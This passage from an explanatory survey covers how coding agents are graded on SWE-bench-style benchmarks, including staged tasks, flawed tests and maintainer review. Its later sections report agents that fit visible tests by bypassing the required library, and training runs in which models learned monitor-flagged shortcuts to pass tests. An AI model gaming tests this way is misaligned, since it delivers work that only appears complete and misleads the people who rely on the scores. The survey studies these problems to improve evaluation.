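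The researchers tested seven open models on 20 such sequences. Without any test results to guide it, the best combination, GLM-5 in mini-SWE-agent, passed an average of 6.2 turns, counting the initial build. Even an agent with a constant 86% chance of passing each turn would last only about that long on average. Many errors involved small details of the instructions, such as a rule that a field couldn't be empty.

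Error messages helped far more than extra attempts alone. In the OpenCode scaffold, GLM-5 passed an average of 4.5 turns without retries. With two retries per turn, it passed 10.7 when told only that the tests had failed, and 57.0 when also given the error messages. By the same calculation, 57 turns corresponds to a per-turn success rate of nearly 99%.

The higher figure measures something different, though, because the agent received feedback from the same tests used to grade it. Sobal and colleagues point out that such detailed feedback is seldom available in practice. The scaffold also had a large effect. With the same retries and error messages, GLM-5 passed only 15.1 turns in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models because of the expense, which they estimated at about $22,700 for one set of 20 sequences with GPT-5.5.

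### How dividing a task changes the measurement

These benchmarks use tasks that their designers wrote or assembled in stages. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, instead took 700 existing tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model rewrite each description as three successive requests. The rewriting had to keep every requirement and add none, and the repository and final tests stayed the same. Using mini-SWE-agent, four models attempted each task three times in both its original and three-request forms.

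Dividing the tasks roughly doubled the agents' costs. The resolve rate rose for some models and fell for others, but most of these changes were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The researchers call this a pilot and report no significance tests, so a small effect on the resolve rate remains possible. To separate the effect of the new wording from that of the division, they also put the three rewritten requests into one message, but they ran this control only once for each of three models.

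One likely reason for the higher cost is that an agent may inspect the code, test it and finish up three times, while the conversation it sends to the model keeps growing. Step counts and costs from a staged benchmark therefore aren't directly comparable with those from a benchmark that gives the whole task at once, even when resolve rates are similar.

Dividing a task doesn't always raise costs. In the experiment by Shastry and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost more than twice as much when it received the whole task at once as when it received it in parts. The all-at-once setting included a separate planning stage and let the agent use all its retries on the combined task.

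Neither form is clearly more realistic. Slinko and colleagues examined 4,782 sessions in which software developers used a coding agent. About half contained a single message, and a third contained three or more.

### The three ways of grading compared

Testing at each stage usually takes fewer test runs than testing every edit, but the later runs get longer if they include all the earlier tests. If each of eight stages adds a set of tests of the same size, the benchmark runs 36 sets in total, compared with 8 if it runs them all once at the end.

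A stage result doesn't show what happened within the stage. Agents spent a median of 45 minutes on each later stage of *Multi-step SWE*, which is long enough to find a solution and then break it. Researchers could also save and test patches within each stage, but half-finished changes would then affect the scores again.

| | After every edit | After every stage | Once, on the final code |
|---|---|---|---|
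| What it detects | When a solution first appeared, and which edit broke or repaired it | Which request the agent failed, and whether later work broke earlier behaviour | Whether the submitted code passes |
| What it costs | One test run per distinct patch, but no extra model calls if the agent doesn't see the results | One test run per stage, often with a growing set of tests; work to design the stages; possibly many more model calls | One test run |
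| What it misreads | A half-finished change can look like damage, and a partial fix that leads nowhere can look like progress | An error from an earlier stage can look like a failure at the current one, and a solution lost within a stage looks like one the agent never found | A run that found a solution and lost it looks the same as one that never came close |

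## How errors in the tests affect step scores and final grades

All three ways of grading depend on the benchmark's tests, which may pass a patch that doesn't solve the problem or fail one that does. Unlike flaky results, these errors recur on every run, so rerunning the tests won't reveal them. Researchers have found many errors of both kinds in SWE-bench.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for tasks in SWE-bench Lite and Verified. They ran these on patches from agents on the December 2024 leaderboards that had passed the original tests. When a patch and the human fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, including 26 in Verified that the original screening had missed. One task required a curve-fitting function in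 the plotting library Seaborn to handle missing data. The original test covered only missing values in both x and y, so one agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when values were missing only from x.

The researchers also found that SWE-bench's test log reader sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. This error had corrupted the lists of required tests for 54% of the tasks in Verified. With the new tests and a corrected log reader, they found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes, 169 of them in Verified.

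*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the human fix, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass. When the researchers ran every test file, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests meant to distinguish a patch from the human fix, found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

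A difference isn't always an error, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug that caused a false error about imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the check in the affected mode, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that were actually imaginary. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' resolve rates by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

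Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher rate with stricter tests. They had a language model write tests for code near the human fix that the existing tests didn't run. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the fix, and they added tests to catch any that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

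Some of those rejections are debatable. In a Django task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text. All 25 passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed the new one, which used other types of value. The human fix does convert the password, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. A stricter test can therefore reject patches for omitting a detail of the human fix as well as for a real fault.

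Neither set of new tests seems to have changed the official scores by March 2026. The leaderboard results in *SWE-ABS* still came from the original tests, and the paper lists separately what each agent would have scored with the *UTBoost* tests. *SWE-ABS* also counts only 10 tasks in Verified as strengthened by *UTBoost*, compared with the 26 reported in *UTBoost* itself.

### What maintainers would accept

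A project's maintainers can reject a patch even if it works. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in Verified, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

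METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Without the adjustment, it was 35 points lower.

The maintainers rejected some of the passing patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others because of poor code quality, which the tests aren't meant to measure. The rejections therefore don't show that half of the passing patches were wrong. Unlike human contributors, the agents also couldn't revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current models.

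The agent may use some of the steps counted in termination lag to improve this kind of quality, but the maintainers saw only final patches, so the study can't show how often this happens.

### Valid fixes that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

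A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the first problem. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A patch without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load, even if it works. The second problem affects a SymPy task based on a change that fixed three issues. The agent sees the description of only one, and models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

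The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and faulty tests are one reason a task might seem difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, although tasks outside the audit may also have flaws. METR found this problem much less often. Maintainers in its study reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one of those tasks. The sample wasn't random, and it was so small that the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

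These flaws also favour models trained on the human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the Django version that introduced it.

After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak to detect an incomplete fix. These errors also make the Pro results from Cim and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues less certain.

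### What happens when the same tests run repeatedly

Suppose a test suite passes 5% of wrong patches. If an agent submits a wrong patch, final-outcome grading has a 5% chance of counting it as a solution. As with flaky tests, step-level scoring gives the suite more opportunities to make this mistake. If a run contains k different wrong patches and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is

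1 − (1 − e)^k

where e is the chance that a wrong patch passes. For four patches, this is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%.

The audits suggest that e is higher than 5% for submitted patches, but they report the share of passing patches that are wrong, while e is the share of wrong patches that pass. Wang and colleagues studied three agents that submitted patches for 1,500 tasks in total. They estimated that about 97 of the passing patches were wrong, and 623 tasks ended in failure. If all of the failures were wrong too, 97 of the 720 wrong submissions passed, or 13%. The same calculation with the *SWE-ABS* figures gives 36%. The rate may be lower for intermediate patches, since an unfinished edit is usually easier to detect than a patch that an agent considered ready to submit.

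However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. The patches in a run often share the same misunderstanding, and if the tests leave out the input that would expose it, every patch may pass. This happened across agents with the 25 Django patches, which all had the same omission and were all passed by the same test. The table shows how much this dependence between errors matters when the average error rate is 5% in every case.

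| How the errors are distributed | Chance that one wrong patch passes | Chance that at least one of four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every suite passes 5% of wrong patches, independently | 5% | 18.5% |
| One suite in ten passes half of all wrong patches, and the rest pass none | 5% | 9.4% |
| One suite in twenty passes every wrong patch, and the rest pass none | 5% | 5% |

### How these errors distort the history of a run

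If a wrong patch passes the tests, the agent can appear to have solved the bug earlier than it did. In the earlier 12-step example, the agent fixed part of the bug at step 4 and the rest at step 6. If the hidden tests had covered only the first part, the patch at step 4 would have passed, and the termination lag would have been 8 steps instead of 6. The edit that completed the fix would have counted as unnecessary work.

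The same error can make an agent appear to have solved the task and then broken its solution. Suppose an agent writes three wrong patches, and the tests mistakenly pass only the second. Grading only the final patch would correctly count this run as a failure.

The data from Cim and colleagues suggest that this mistake isn't very common, at least for Qwen3-Coder on Verified. The final patch failed in 281 of its 500 runs, and only about two of those runs contained an earlier patch that passed. If each of the 281 had contained just one other wrong patch, with an independent 5% chance of passing, we would expect about 14 apparent losses. The actual number may be lower because many of these runs had only one distinct patch, or because the errors are strongly correlated. Laguna had 15 apparent losses on Verified, so more of them could be mistakes of this kind. The five lost solutions that Kim and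 colleagues confirmed are not mistakes of this kind, because each was identical to the human fix.

Tests that reject valid fixes make the first passing patch appear too late or not at all. Suppose an agent fixes the Pylint issue at step 10 but doesn't give its function the name the tests require until step 15. Step-level scoring would place the solution at step 15. If the agent never chose that name, the run would have no passing patch and would be excluded from the lag statistics.

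These tests can also make a working solution seem to break. If the agent happened to use the name get_annotation at step 10 and changed it to a clearer one at step 15, every test in the file would then fail.

The errors in the two directions don't reliably cancel. They tend to affect different tasks, and an average lag can look reasonable even if it's too long for some runs and too short for others. Separate results for each test sometimes help. In the SymPy task, they could show that the agent had fixed the issue in the description, if separate tests cover the three issues. They don't help in the Pylint task, because the missing name prevents all the tests in the file from running.

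### Would step scores expose Lucky Passes?

AGENTLENS (Sahoo et al., May 2026) divides its 122 Lucky Passes, runs that passed despite a poor process, into five types. Step-level scoring would make some types easier to recognise, but not others.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Share | What step-level scoring would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with little planning | 34.4% | Several failing patches before the first pass, if the attempts changed the code |
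| Incomplete fix that passes because of gaps in the tests | 33.6% | An ordinary solution |
| Small fix with no verification | 15.6% | An early pass and a short lag |
| Unusual but valid approach | 12.3% | An ordinary solution |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 4.1% | A long lag, but only if the exploration came after the first pass |

Step-level scoring would therefore be most useful for the first type, which makes up about a third of Lucky Passes. Even then, several failing patches might reflect a careful agent working through a difficult problem. A retry that doesn't change the code wouldn't affect the scores. Sahoo and colleagues found that blind retries wasted an average of 11.4 steps per instance in Lucky Passes, compared with 2.7 in the best runs.

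Incomplete fixes and unverified fixes together make up 49% of Lucky Passes, and step scores could make them look better than careful work. An agent that submits its first patch without checking it has almost no termination lag. An agent that makes an incomplete fix gets full credit, because the intermediate tests have the same gaps as the final ones.

The researchers assigned these types automatically, using signals such as how much of the known successful routes a run covered. They didn't write new tests to confirm that the incomplete fixes were wrong, so the 33.6% isn't a measured error rate. The label "Lucky" may not fit the unusual but valid approaches.

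### When the agent can see the results

The errors described so far affect only the score, because the agent doesn't know how its patches did on the hidden tests. An agent that does know can adjust its work to the tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied this in June 2026 with two agents in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Each agent had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. The researchers graded the result with 222 tests of its behaviour.

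In one condition, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Only one of those two conditions used a prompt that included a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal.

The tests had to use the table on a web page, so they ran on a small demonstration program that was supposed to call the library. Ma and colleagues also checked whether the program called the library for four features: selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. Each row of results covers three runs, or 12 features.

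| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Features that bypassed the library, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 in every run | 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221 and 222 | 6 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 in every run | 4 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 10 |

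Access to the tests helped the agents match the original's behaviour almost perfectly, but in 7 of the 12 runs with access, at least one feature worked only in the demonstration program. The library's version was missing or unused. In one run, GPT-5.5 scored 221 with a single 1,758-line file and no library. The run that scored 161 also fits this pattern, because the agent never ran the test suite and delivered a real but incomplete library.

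To confirm that a library's code was unused, the researchers replaced parts of it with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a Claude run that did use its library.

The tests were correct, since a complete library would have passed all 222, but they didn't check whether the features were in the library, which was the main requirement. The study covers only one task and 18 runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also compares agents with and without access to the tests, so it can't show whether running the tests after every edit would be worse than running them occasionally.

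### When the results become a training reward

Training can reinforce the effects of test errors over thousands of runs. *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) points out that passing a wrong patch trains the model to repeat the mistake, while failing a valid patch discourages good work. A model may also learn to pass the tests by a shortcut instead of solving the task as intended.

The Qwen Team measured this with a monitor that flagged suspicious actions in each run. They trained one version of a model on test results alone and another on test results plus a penalty for flagged behaviour. The rates below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

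| Training | All passing runs | Passing runs with a flagged shortcut | Passing runs without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| With the monitor's penalty | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

Final-outcome grading would rank the first version higher, although the second solved far more tasks without a flagged shortcut. The ordinary pass rate could keep rising during training while the rate of legitimate solutions fell. But the researchers used the same kind of monitor to train the second version and to evaluate both, so the last column may still include solutions with shortcuts the monitor missed. They tried to reduce this problem by regularly reviewing recent runs and adding new patterns to the monitor.

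Step-level scoring wouldn't be a good substitute for the monitor. A run in which the agent took a shortcut might go from no patch to a passing one in a single edit, but many legitimate runs do the same, including most of Qwen3-Coder's successful runs on Verified.

### Does more frequent testing add pressure?

Running the tests more often can't encourage the agent to fit them if it never sees the results and they don't affect its score or training. Pressure to fit the tests comes from using their results to make choices, such as which patch to count, what the agent does next or which actions to reinforce.

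The simplest case is using test results to choose a patch. If a benchmark gave credit for any passing patch in a run, every wrong patch would be another chance to pass by mistake. The 18.5% in the earlier calculation would then become an error in the grade. Yang and colleagues' hindsight bounds could have a milder version of this problem. They used the hidden tests to choose where each run should have stopped, and some of those stopping points may be at wrong patches that happened to pass.

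*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. In one study of older repair programs, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving the program more possible patches to search could even reduce the number of correct repairs, because it was more likely to find a wrong patch that passed before it found a correct one. Wu and colleagues caution that these ratios apply only to the older programs, but a model that samples many patches also has more chances to find one that passes because of a gap in the tests.

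In training, step-level rewards can reinforce wrong patches in the middle of a run as well as at the end. Rewards based on changes in the score may also miss a real improvement, because an edit that completes a fix doesn't change the score if the incomplete version already passed every test.

We don't know how large these effects are for coding agents. Xu et al. and Cui et al. found that scoring intermediate patches raised pass rates on tasks outside the training set, so their models hadn't just memorised particular tests. But we can't tell from pass rates whether the additional passing patches were correct. To test this directly, researchers could train models with the same tests run at different frequencies, then have people or a stronger test suite check the final patches.

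### Separate tests, stronger tests and human review

One remedy is to use one set of tests for intermediate patches and another for the final grade. Suppose each set passes 5% of wrong patches, and an agent makes up to four wrong patches, submitting the first that passes the first set. If the errors are independent, the agent has an 18.5% chance of submitting a wrong patch, and about a 0.9% chance (0.185 × 0.05) of submitting one that also passes the second set. In practice the risk would be higher, because both sets may leave out the same input.

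Most SWE-bench tasks have too few fail-to-pass tests to split between step scores and the final grade, so researchers could instead run the benchmark's tests on intermediate patches and write new ones for the final grade. They would need to run both sets on the final patch. Otherwise, a patch could pass the benchmark's tests after the last edit and fail the new ones at submission, and the agent would seem to have broken its patch even though the code hadn't changed.

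Wu and colleagues distinguish between hiding a new test from the agent until it has finished and making the test independent of the agent's assumptions. If the same model writes both the patch and the test, it may misread the issue the same way both times, even if the test stays hidden.

Stronger tests would improve both kinds of grading. The easiest step is to run all of a project's functional tests, which would have caught the 7.8% of passing patches that broke something elsewhere. Writing new tests is also fairly cheap. It cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees in *UTBoost*, although running the tests on all the patches took 300 hours. If researchers have saved every intermediate patch, they can add tests later and recheck which patch passes first without rerunning the agents.

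New tests can introduce new errors, so researchers need to check that the tests accept valid alternatives to the human fix. In *SWE-ABS*, three language models voted on whether each variant of the fix was equivalent to the original, and another step loosened any test that rejected an equivalent variant, but the votes can be wrong. The Qwen Team used an AI judge to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Models trained on the remaining tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro, and about as well on Verified. The judge was more reliable at deciding whether the instructions were clear than whether the tests matched them.

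Human review is too slow for every intermediate patch, but researchers could use it where step-level scoring is most likely to mislead. Cim and colleagues counted few permanently lost solutions, so a reviewer could read the last passing patch in each of those runs and decide whether it had solved the problem. Including some human-written fixes would show how strict the reviewer is, which matters because the maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged. Reviewers should also be able to answer "uncertain", as Wang and colleagues did for two-thirds of the patches they examined.
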